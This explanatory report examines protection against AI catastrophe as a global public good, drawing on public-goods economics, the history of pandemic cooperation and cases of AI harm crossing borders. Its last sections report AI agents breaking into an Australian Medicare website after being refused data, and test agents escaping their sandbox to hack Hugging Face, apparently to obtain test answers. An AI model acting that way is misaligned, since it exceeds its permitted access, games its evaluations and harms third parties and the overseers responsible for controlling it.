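# AI risk and global public goods: why countries under-protect against a collapse they would all share

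## What a global public good is, and which part of AI risk counts as one

A global public good benefits people in practically all countries, nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. The idea grew out of an older question in economics about what governments should pay for. Since 2024, scientists and governments have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), often to protection against the disasters that very capable AI systems might cause.

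People tend to pay too little for public goods because each can benefit from what others pay for. If protection against an AI catastrophe is a global public good, countries will spend too little on it even when every government understands the danger. But people use the term "global public good" for several different things connected with AI, and this prediction does not hold equally for all of them.

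### Two tests, four kinds of good

A good is non-rival when one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. A radio broadcast is non-rival because a new listener takes nothing away from the others. A scientific article is also non-rival among countries, since a reader in Lagos leaves it intact for a reader in Oslo. A good is non-excludable when nobody can, in practice, keep others from using it. A town cannot light a street lamp only for pedestrians who paid their taxes, and no state can keep every other state's boats away from fish in the open ocean.

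A good can have one of these properties without the other. A journal's publisher can lock out readers who have no subscription, and a tuna that one boat lands is gone for all the others. Economists therefore sort goods into four kinds, according to which of the two properties they have. The international examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

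| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a loaf of bread; an oil reserve that crosses a border | Common good: mushrooms in an open forest; ocean fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club good: a subscription television channel; satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a street lamp; a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, a low risk of world war |

Few goods fully pass both tests. The economist James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the textbook definition highly restrictive, since it requires that a good be equally available to every member of the community and that an extra user cost nothing. Inge Kaul and Raul Mendoza, whose definition appears in the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?*, hold that how public and how global a good becomes is usually a policy choice. For example, a government that puts its research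 behind a password turns a public good into a club good, and it can later reverse that decision.

### Free riding and spillovers

Free riding means benefiting from protection without helping to pay for it. Suppose a hundred households live behind a river dike, and £100 of extra work on the dike would save each of them £5 in flood damage. The work would save them £500 in total, but no household will spend £100 to save itself £5. Each hopes the others will pay, so the work isn't done.

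The economist Richard Musgrave set out this reasoning in a footnote in 1939. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, considers it the first clear statement of the argument in English. Musgrave wrote that where many people share the cost of a service, one person who pays less hardly changes the total, so that person gains and nobody retaliates. Once everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. He assumed selfishness only for the sake of argument, having written two years earlier that both egoism and altruism drive political action. Likewise, self-interest leads states to free ride, but a government with other motives may pay anyway.

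A spillover, which economists call an externality, is a harm or benefit that one country's action brings to other countries. Smoke that drifts over a border is a harmful spillover, and a vaccination campaign that keeps a disease from reaching the neighbours is a helpful one. A helpful spillover is a public good when it reaches everyone and nobody can be cut off from it. Companies' actions have spillovers too, on a smaller scale. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a developer pays the whole cost of making its AI systems safe but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety even before governments start to free ride on one another.

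### The risk is the bad and its reduction is the good

The risk of a worldwide collapse is a public bad, a danger that nobody can opt out of. Reducing that risk is the global public good, though writers sometimes loosely call AI risk itself one.

A public bad must also be non-rival and non-excludable, meaning that harm to one party does not spare another and no one can opt out. Burglary doesn't qualify, because a burglar who spends the night in one house leaves the neighbours alone, so a strong lock partly protects its owner by sending the burglar next door. A worldwide collapse would meet both conditions, since the ruin of one country would not spare another and no country could exempt itself.

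Three things that people call public goods need separating here.

AI technology is the weakest candidate for a global public good. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn customers away, and every answer uses chips and electricity that could have served somebody else. Access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, therefore looks like a club good or even a private one. Developers who publish a model's files for anyone to download bring it closer to a public good, since copying costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies, but users still need chips to run it. Governments can also restrict access, and Blomquist and colleagues cite the American restrictions of January 2025 on transferring AI technology abroad. People who call AI a global public good usually mean that everyone *ought* to have access to it, which is a political aim.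 Economists use the term for goods that people cannot be kept from using and that one person's use does not reduce for others.

Knowledge about safety comes closer to being a public good. A method for detecting deception in a model is non-rival, since any number of laboratories can use it at once. Firms can exclude others for a while by keeping a method secret, but Blomquist and colleagues expect most such findings to spread because researchers in the field usually publish openly. The researchers, money and computing power needed to produce this knowledge are rival and excludable.

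The absence of an AI catastrophe passes both tests. Every country benefits from it, including those that did nothing to prevent a collapse, and one country's survival takes nothing from another's. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish the core good from the tools that help to provide it. A safety technique may be secret, or may also make AI more powerful, but the safety of the world is still a public good.

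### Three classes of harm

Even the absence of harm from AI is a global public good only where the harm itself would be global. Three classes of harm recur in what follows:

- National harm is damage from AI that falls mainly on people in one country, such as a faulty program that cuts off welfare payments to people entitled to them.
- Cross-border harm starts in one country and reaches some others, as when an AI-assisted cyberattack on one hospital network spreads to the networks of neighbouring states.
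- Universal collapse is a breakdown of society, or a loss of human control over AI, severe enough to reach every country whatever its own policy.

The classes group harms by how far they reach, not by how severe they are. An AI failure that brings down one country's power grid for a month could kill thousands of people and still be a national harm. Preventing it is a public good inside that country, where the government can raise taxes to pay for prevention and voters can punish neglect. Protection against cross-border harm is a public good for the countries within reach. Only protection against universal collapse is a global public good in the full sense, however likely or unlikely that collapse is, because the class depends on who would suffer.

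The claim that AI safety is a global public good is too broad. Blomquist and colleagues count measures against biased algorithms and privacy violations as AI safety, and much of the benefit of those measures goes to the country that adopts them.

### How the phrase reached AI

Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern mathematical form in 1954. His paper was two and a half pages long and dealt with what he called collective consumption goods (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Textbooks tend to credit him with the two tests for a public good, but Desmarais-Tremblay traces them to Musgrave, who first combined them in a definition in 1969 and published the four-way table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. Buchanan introduced the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964. A year later, Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective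 Action* extended the free-rider argument from taxes to collective action in general.

Samuelson and Musgrave asked what a state should buy with its taxes. A state can deal with free riding by making people pay, but the most obvious difficulty in applying the idea internationally is that no world government exists to collect taxes. In 1999 the United Nations Development Programme published *Global Public Goods*, a collection by Kaul, Grunberg and Stern. Its contributors argued that development aid had already broadened into managing shared global problems, including the ozone hole, climate change, HIV and financial volatility. Gwin (1999), in *Comments on "Global Public Goods"*, praised the editors for extending an old concept from the theory of government to the international realm. UNIDO's *Public Goods for Economic Development* (2008) lists the International Monetary Fund among the agencies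 that adopted the term. *Financing and Providing Global Public Goods* (2001), however, describes major difficulties in stretching the concept beyond its narrow economic scope and applying it to the world.

AI entered this literature in 2024, when a group of Chinese academics presented the report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. The statement that drew most attention abroad came from Venice, where Chinese and Western scientists met from 6 to 8 September for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety. According to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public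 Good*, compared the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

The argument in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is short. Loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could bring catastrophe to all of humanity; the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist; and because the risks are global, states should recognise AI safety as a global public good and work towards governing it together. The signatories made three proposals:

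- States should set up an international body that brings their AI safety authorities together and sees that each adopts minimum measures, such as registering powerful models and agreeing on "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response.
- Developers whose models exceed set levels of capability should have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and submit it to independent audit.
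- Governments and philanthropists should fund independent research into safety and into ways of checking what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their systems. The archived text puts the eventual size of these funds at "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. In the version that Gardels printed, the figure is a third.

The scientists did not apply the two tests, but their case rests on preventing universal collapse, which meets both. They also recognised that no global authority can tax states to fund this protection. They suggested that states could enforce the rules on one another by opening their markets only to countries that comply. No government signed the statement, so it binds nobody.

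Blomquist and colleagues published the fullest examination of AI safety as a global public good in March 2025. The sixteen authors came from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, and not all of them agreed with every point. They argue that the concept explains why markets and single governments will underinvest, gives finance ministries a reason to spend, and points towards institutions that other fields have already tried. It also allows for a large state providing safety out of self-interest, when its own share of the benefit justifies the cost. Some safety tasks need a single breakthrough, some need care in every country, and others depend on the sum of what all countries do.

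The paper raises three difficulties with these uses. Treating safety as everybody's responsibility may let the few companies and states that build frontier AI escape theirs. Safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Incident reports and shutdown mechanisms can be shared with little worry, but research on how models work inside may help a rival build stronger ones. Finally, safety rules may hold back poorer countries, which have contributed least to the danger.

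These difficulties don't show that the absence of catastrophe fails the tests for a global public good. They concern who should act, what they can safely share and who bears the cost, and they would arise for any global public good with a few powerful producers. The paper's suggestion of building up from national rules is more doubtful for preventing collapse, because it depends on accidents small enough to learn from. Its model is nuclear safety, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States that later fed into international standards.

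### Who uses the phrase, and for what

Within weeks of the Venice meeting, people were using the phrase in other senses. The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration, which researchers launched around the UN General Assembly that September, wanted to foster AI itself as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*. Bengio, who had just signed the Venice statement, was one of the declaration's two sponsors. That same month, the UN's advisory body on AI used the term for pooled scientific knowledge.

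Chinese officials mostly use the term "public good" for AI technology and the rules and services around it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and KBC's *Toward a Shared Future* reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said much the same at a press briefing. In November 2025 President Xi Jinping told Asian and Pacific leaders that a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, would provide "public goods on AI". Reuters (2025) reported the proposal alongside Washington's rejection of efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. In June 2026 China was still preparing to found the organisation, according to a government press conference reported by Fudan University (2026). Offering technology and standards may be generous and may also win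 influence, but it is different from paying to prevent a collapse.

*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) asks why experts who agree that AI threatens human survival still return from each conference to fierce competition. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, answers that defining the risk has become part of the competition, because whoever gets a definition accepted as scientific consensus gains power over markets and rules. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, where its experience as a regulator counts, and China challenges Western dominance by calling AI safety a global public good. Dong does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary. The paper recommends letting different systems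 of governance compete and learn from each other instead of seeking one global agreement.

The criticism is a fair explanation of why governments put some risks on the agenda and leave others off. It has less force against the two tests, because whether a harm would reach every country does not depend on who warns about it. Dong's remedy suits national harms well, since a country that regulates badly suffers from its own mistake and the others can watch. In a universal collapse, the others would suffer from that mistake too.

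## What pandemics show about harm that crosses borders

Infectious disease is the most familiar cross-border harm, and governments have been negotiating over it since 1851. They have at times agreed on rules, paid for joint protection and kept their word when a severe epidemic arrived, but usually late. When COVID-19 came, most of them looked after their own people first. This record casts doubt on the belief, which underlies many comparisons of AI with pandemics, that countries cooperate once they can see a danger coming over the border.

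### Cholera and the sanitary conferences

Cholera spread from India to Europe around 1830 and returned in repeated waves. Each port set its own quarantine rules and might hold a ship offshore for weeks. In July 1851 twelve states met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, hoping to agree on common rules. Each sent a doctor and a diplomat. After six months they had a draft convention, but only three states ratified it, and two of those later withdrew.

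Every government there wanted less cholera, but quarantine cost some far more than others. Mediterranean countries wanted strict rules because ships from the East reached their ports first. Britain carried much of the trade with India, and after the Suez Canal opened in 1869, most of the ships passing through it were British, so every day of quarantine cost British merchants money. Doctors still disagreed about whether cholera passed between people or came from foul air, so British delegates could argue that quarantine was expensive and useless.

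Five more conferences, the last in Rome in 1885, failed to produce a convention that took effect. Robert Koch had identified the cholera bacterium by 1884 and was a delegate in Rome, so better science wasn't enough by itself. The first convention to take effect was agreed in Venice in 1892 and covered only shipping through the Suez Canal. Later that year cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg. At Dresden in 1893 states promised to notify one another of outbreaks and accepted limits on the restrictions each could impose on the others' ships and goods.

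The first convention came forty-one years after the Paris meeting, and cholera kept crossing borders in the meantime. The conventions were also modest. They spread information and made each country's self-protection less costly to its neighbours' trade, but they did not pay for the clean water that stops cholera.

### Smallpox

Governments did much better with smallpox, though they nearly didn't start. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, eradicate the disease worldwide. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, agreed in 1959, but governments contributed very little for the next seven years. In 1966 the Assembly approved a proper budget of about $2.4 million a year by a margin of two votes. The WHO's Director-General, Marcelino Candau, doubted that eradication was possible, and the organisation's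 malaria campaign was already faltering.

In the late 1960s, smallpox was infecting more than ten million people a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. The United States had not had an outbreak since 1949, but it still had to vaccinate its children and check travellers because one infected passenger could bring the disease back. This cost roughly $150 million in 1968 alone, and the vaccine killed nine Americans that year.

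The WHO's official history of the smallpox eradication campaign puts its cost from 1967 to 1979 at about $300 million. The countries where smallpox was still spreading paid around $200 million, and foreign donors gave $98 million. This total foreign aid was less than the United States had spent in a single year protecting itself from the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and every country could then stop vaccinating, including those that had given nothing to the campaign.

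The eradication of smallpox is the clearest success among global public goods. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States ran campaigns in twenty countries of West and Central Africa, even though the two were Cold War rivals. Self-interest was reason enough for each to help, because eradication would save it money at home.

But few diseases are as easy to eradicate as smallpox. It had no animal host, almost every case could be identified by its rash, and one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat protected people for years. There was enough vaccine that sending doses to Ethiopia didn't deprive children in Ohio. Polio has been much harder to eradicate because most people who carry it have no symptoms. In 1988, governments set out to eradicate it by 2000, but 25 years after that deadline it was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

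### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, the main treaty-like rules on outbreaks, grew out of the old sanitary conventions. They bind every WHO member state that does not formally object. The World Health Assembly adopted the first version in 1951, and by the end of the century the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. The virus reached more than two dozen countries, infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. In 2005 governments agreed on far wider rules covering any event that could spread disease internationally. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, and must maintain the laboratories and surveillance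 needed to detect one. In return, other countries should avoid interfering with travel and trade more than the danger requires.

The 2005 rules, which SARS prompted, were an advance, but no body could check whether governments complied. The rules also came with no fund to help poor countries build the required laboratories. Only about a fifth of countries said they had met the requirements by the 2012 deadline.

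COVID-19 led to another revision of the International Health Regulations. The United States proposed a package of changes in January 2022, and other countries added their own, bringing the total to more than 300. A much smaller set passed in June 2024 and took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The amendments add a top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee where states can discuss how well the rules are working. Developing countries had asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stricter check on compliance than the committee provides.

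The Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, calls the improvements significant in *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026). They do not apply everywhere because eleven states rejected them, including the United States, which had started the process. Seven of the eleven were waiting for their parliaments to approve, but the American, Argentine, Israeli and Italian objections appear to be political.

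### COVID-19

By 2020, countries had a century and a half of practice in cooperating against disease, binding rules and a permanent organisation. Anyone could follow the spread of the virus daily on a map. In early 2021, political leaders from every region called for a pandemic treaty, arguing that "no one is safe until everyone is safe" (quoted in the Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement*, 2026), but their governments were by then acting on a different principle.

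Protective equipment ran short first. By April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports, mostly of masks, gloves and other medical goods. Germany and France blocked mask exports even to other members of the European Union, although free trade among members is one of its foundations. Some countries without their own factories couldn't buy the equipment they needed.

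The same thing happened with vaccines, on a larger scale. By early 2021 high-income countries had about 16% of the world's people and had bought about 60% of the doses on order. Canada had secured enough to vaccinate its population about five times over. Governments bought extra doses partly as insurance, because they placed their orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But they were slow to share the surplus once they knew. In January 2021 the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had administered 25.

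Governments had foreseen the problem and set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them out. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. Rich countries that had funded COVAX were also bidding against it for the same doses. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the Indian government held back exports from COVAX's main supplier, the Serum Institute. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed in December 2023.

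The missing money was small compared with the potential gain. In May 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund estimated that it would cost $50 billion to vaccinate at least 40% of people in every country by the end of that year and to provide tests and treatment. Rich countries would have paid most of it. The staff expected that ending the pandemic sooner would add about $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025, with around 40% of that going to those same countries. Such forecasts are uncertain, but even a gain one-fiftieth as large would have exceeded the cost. Governments missed the vaccination target in most poor countries. Blomquist and colleagues cite medical supplies and fair vaccine distribution as cases of under-provision. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) treat the disjointed response as a warning.

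Scientific cooperation went better. On 11 January 2020 a laboratory in Shanghai put the genome of the virus online, and vaccine developers elsewhere began work within days without needing a sample. But the release was partly one team's decision, as the Chinese authorities had not yet released the sequence. They closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification".

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

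On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the treaty that leaders had called for. WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they postponed so that they could adopt the rest. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. It explicitly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

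The annex addresses a failed exchange in 2020 and 2021, when poorer countries shared samples quickly but were last in line for vaccines. The main clause that depends on it covers medical products such as vaccines, tests and treatments. In an emergency, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their output and reserve a further 10% for the WHO at cost (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, 2026). The WHO would receive this 20% as it was produced and distribute it by risk and need (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). People received about nine billion vaccine doses in 2021, and a fifth of that is 1.8 billion, twice what COVAX delivered.

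The negotiators disagree mainly about what manufacturers must promise, and when. The African states propose that countries keep control of the samples and genetic data they provide, and that companies sign a binding contract to share benefits before they get access. The European Union would link existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with easier access for some users. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation, points out that both plans include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO. Europeans fear that contracts covering everyone from the first stage of research would slow science, burden small firms and drive users to get their data elsewhere. Access is the one thing developing countries can bargain with, and that leverage is gone once they grant it. UA.News' *Anne-Claire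 Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said they do not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

The World Health Assembly had expected to settle the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) in May 2026, but it extended the talks by a year. In September the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was holding up the whole agreement. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush. An Ebola epidemic was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo at the time. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, though its chairs said there had been significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès"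 en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds for January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new deadline.

### The American withdrawal

The WHO has lost its largest funder. The United States gave it more than $1.2 billion in 2022 and 2023, about 18% of its budget, according to Polskie Radio. President Trump announced in January 2025 that the country would withdraw, and a year later his government declared the process complete. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the CDC, the American public health agency, accuses the WHO of declaring an emergency too late in 2020, praising China despite evidence that it had suppressed information, and failing to reform. The government says it will work directly with other countries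 instead.

The WHO has not accepted the American exit. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it had paid its dues, but it still owes about $280 million. According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026), member states agreed in May 2026 to suspend its vote from May 2027 if the debt remains. That threat is unlikely to sway a government that has already left. After losing American money, the WHO cut its base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Argentina has also announced its departure, though the Assembly has declined to recognise it.

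Part of the American complaint is that the WHO did its job badly, and one can believe that and still want outbreaks caught early, so calling this free riding is too simple. The effect is similar, though, because Americans are safer if the WHO helps stop an outbreak in Central Africa, whether or not their government paid. But the United States can keep to itself what it learns about outbreaks through private arrangements with single countries, which makes that information closer to a club good.

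### Why a good reason to act was not enough

So far, harm that visibly crossed borders has given governments a motive to cooperate. The cholera epidemic in Hamburg came before the Dresden convention, SARS before the 2005 International Health Regulations, and COVID-19 before the Pandemic Agreement. But whether governments then paid for joint protection depended on the kind of protection.

A dose of vaccine is a private good, but the drop in infections that follows is a public good, and a country that gives doses away gets only part of that benefit. Suppose a million doses would save 100 lives if given to healthy adults at home. Sent abroad, they would save 2,000 lives among elderly people and nurses there, and another 30 at home by slowing the spread. If everyone's lives count equally, the doses should go abroad, but a government that counts only its own citizens compares 100 with 30 and keeps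 them. Its voters insist on going first partly because they see the danger clearly.

Fear of infection can push a country towards joint protection or towards its own stockpile. Paying for vaccination in Africa was the cheapest way for Americans to protect themselves from smallpox, whereas in 2021 vaccinating their own population was the quickest protection against COVID-19.

### What made cooperation easier or harder

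Five features of disease explain much of this record. A pathogen designed with AI's help would share most of them, but a universal collapse caused by losing control of AI would share few. Not all of these differences make cooperation harder.

People could watch cholera move from port to port and count the dead, so no government had to persuade its citizens that the danger was real. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that AI rules, too, may have to wait for a visible crisis. But visible contagion also makes foreigners look like the threat, and quarantine was usually the first response. If AI systems were gradually slipping out of human control, people might not be able to see it happening.

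Sequencing can now identify a virus in days and often show roughly where an outbreak began. For decades, delegates to the international sanitary conferences could not agree on what caused the diseases they were trying to control. By contrast, scientists identified the SARS virus within weeks of the WHO's global alert. Knowing the source also invites blame, which gives governments a reason to hide outbreaks. When scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from the region, which may discourage governments from reporting future variants.

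Governments could revise their pandemic rules because they survived each failure. The 2005 International Health Regulations faced eleven international outbreaks between 2009 and 2024, enough to show where they were weak. Because outbreaks recur, a country that cheats during one can also face consequences in the next. Smaller AI accidents may offer some practice, but nobody could revise the rules after a universal collapse.

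New Zealand shut its border in March 2020 and kept deaths low until most of its people had been vaccinated. A country that can do this depends less on other countries controlling the disease. But the cost of guarding a border grows over time, and donors paid for smallpox eradication because keeping the disease out forever would have cost more. Closing the border would not protect any country from a universal collapse, so a government that understood the danger would have one less reason to prefer protecting itself alone.

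Sharing between countries broke down most badly when goods were scarce, as masks were in 2020 and vaccines in 2021. It held up better for the coronavirus genome, which any number of laboratories could use at once, and for smallpox vaccine, because there was enough of it. Methods for keeping AI systems under control are like the genome in that many countries could use them at once, but countries already compete for the specialists and computing power needed to find them.

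## Which AI harms stay in one country and which do not

Most of the harm AI has done so far has stayed within one country. When a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, the victim and the organisation responsible are usually subject to the same courts, and people in other countries are unaffected. Many governments therefore treat AI as a domestic matter, like employment law or road safety.

### The case for national responsibility

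A Dutch scandal is probably the best evidence that some AI harms stay in one country and that its own institutions can deal with them. Over several years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, partly because of a risk-scoring program that rated applicants as riskier if they were not Dutch citizens. Journalists and members of parliament exposed this, the government resigned in January 2021, and the state began compensating the families.

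Australia also divides the work among its own ministries. The communications minister leads on a law making AI companies responsible for building in safety, and the attorney-general leads on privacy, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. Australia's National AI Plan covers retraining for workers and criminal penalties for deepfake abuse, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025).

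This arrangement suits harms whose victims can vote against the people who make the rules. Governments also differ over how much privacy or risk their citizens will accept, so a single worldwide rule would please few of them. These harms are already happening. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists car crashes, biased hiring and leaked personal data among the individual and local harms, and cites a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

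Biased decisions and failures in public services are the easiest harms for one country to handle alone, because local courts can reach the organisation that uses the software even when a foreign company wrote it. Job losses are harder to handle nationally. An American bank that replaces its telephone staff with software may put people out of work in Manila, and the Philippine government then pays for retraining while the bank keeps the savings. Fraud routinely crosses borders. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes to pose as colleagues.

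Governments usually surveil their own citizens, so the harm is national, but national law offers little protection when the government is doing the watching. The surveillance tools may also come from another country. GZERO Media reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, an American AI developer, had disclosed that China used the company's AI to monitor the Uyghur minority.

### How harm leaves the country where it starts

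A company can sell an AI service in a hundred countries from one set of computers, so a bad decision about safeguards takes effect in all of them at once. Even a small harm can cross a border this way. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal.

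Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, copies can spread further than a service would. Tran imagines a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a model published by Meta. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the firm is fairly easy to hold accountable under local law, but nobody has settled whether Meta would owe the patients anything.

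Computers worldwide also run the same browsers and programming languages, so one flaw can expose millions of them. In October 2026, Australia had to take down and urgently repair several government websites after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In June, Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes counterparts had warned that AI was shortening the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). Repairs spread through shared software too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites Mozilla's report that an Anthropic model had found 271 flaws fixed in a single Firefox release. Users everywhere could install that release, whether or not their governments had done anything about AI.

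An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for instance by searching websites and running code. An agent on the internet can reach a computer in another country as easily as one in the next room.

Finance and trade can spread harm to countries that barely use AI. In 2017, malware aimed at Ukraine spread through the networks of multinational companies and halted ports run by the Danish shipping company Maersk in several other countries. That attack did not involve AI, but Tran expects AI to be capable of similar shocks, including sudden market crashes that would need a quick joint response from several governments. So far, there is less direct evidence for harm spreading through finance and trade than for the other routes.

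### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. On 19 June Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's later review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from emails the government gave to parliament.

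OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Government staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

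So a system built by an American company harmed an Australian agency. The damage was slight, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. Australia could repair the website, and it ordered an urgent review of outdated government computers (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)). It also held an inquiry, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon to apologise, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

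The Australian government promises a dedicated AI safety regulator and compulsory reporting of incidents. Its advisers have suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Legislation is due in 2027. Such laws can influence a company that wants Australian customers, but they would have much less influence on a foreign developer with no business in the country.

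### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company whose website developers around the world use to share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. Agents escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers. They were active there for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

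OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so American courts can deal with the hack. An advocacy group has asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these claims, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

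Legally, this is a domestic dispute, but Hugging Face also has users outside the United States. If the agents had tampered with the models stored there, developers in dozens of countries might have downloaded the altered versions. Regulators in those countries would have had no say over the test that caused the damage and probably wouldn't have known about it.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. Users uploaded photographs of real people, some of them children, and told Grok to undress them. Geopolitical Monitor (2026) lists how governments responded. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, France widened an existing one, and India demanded reports. The European Commission ordered X, the social network through which many people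 use Grok, to keep its internal documents, and California sent an order to stop. The company responded by complying "in jurisdictions where it is illegal".

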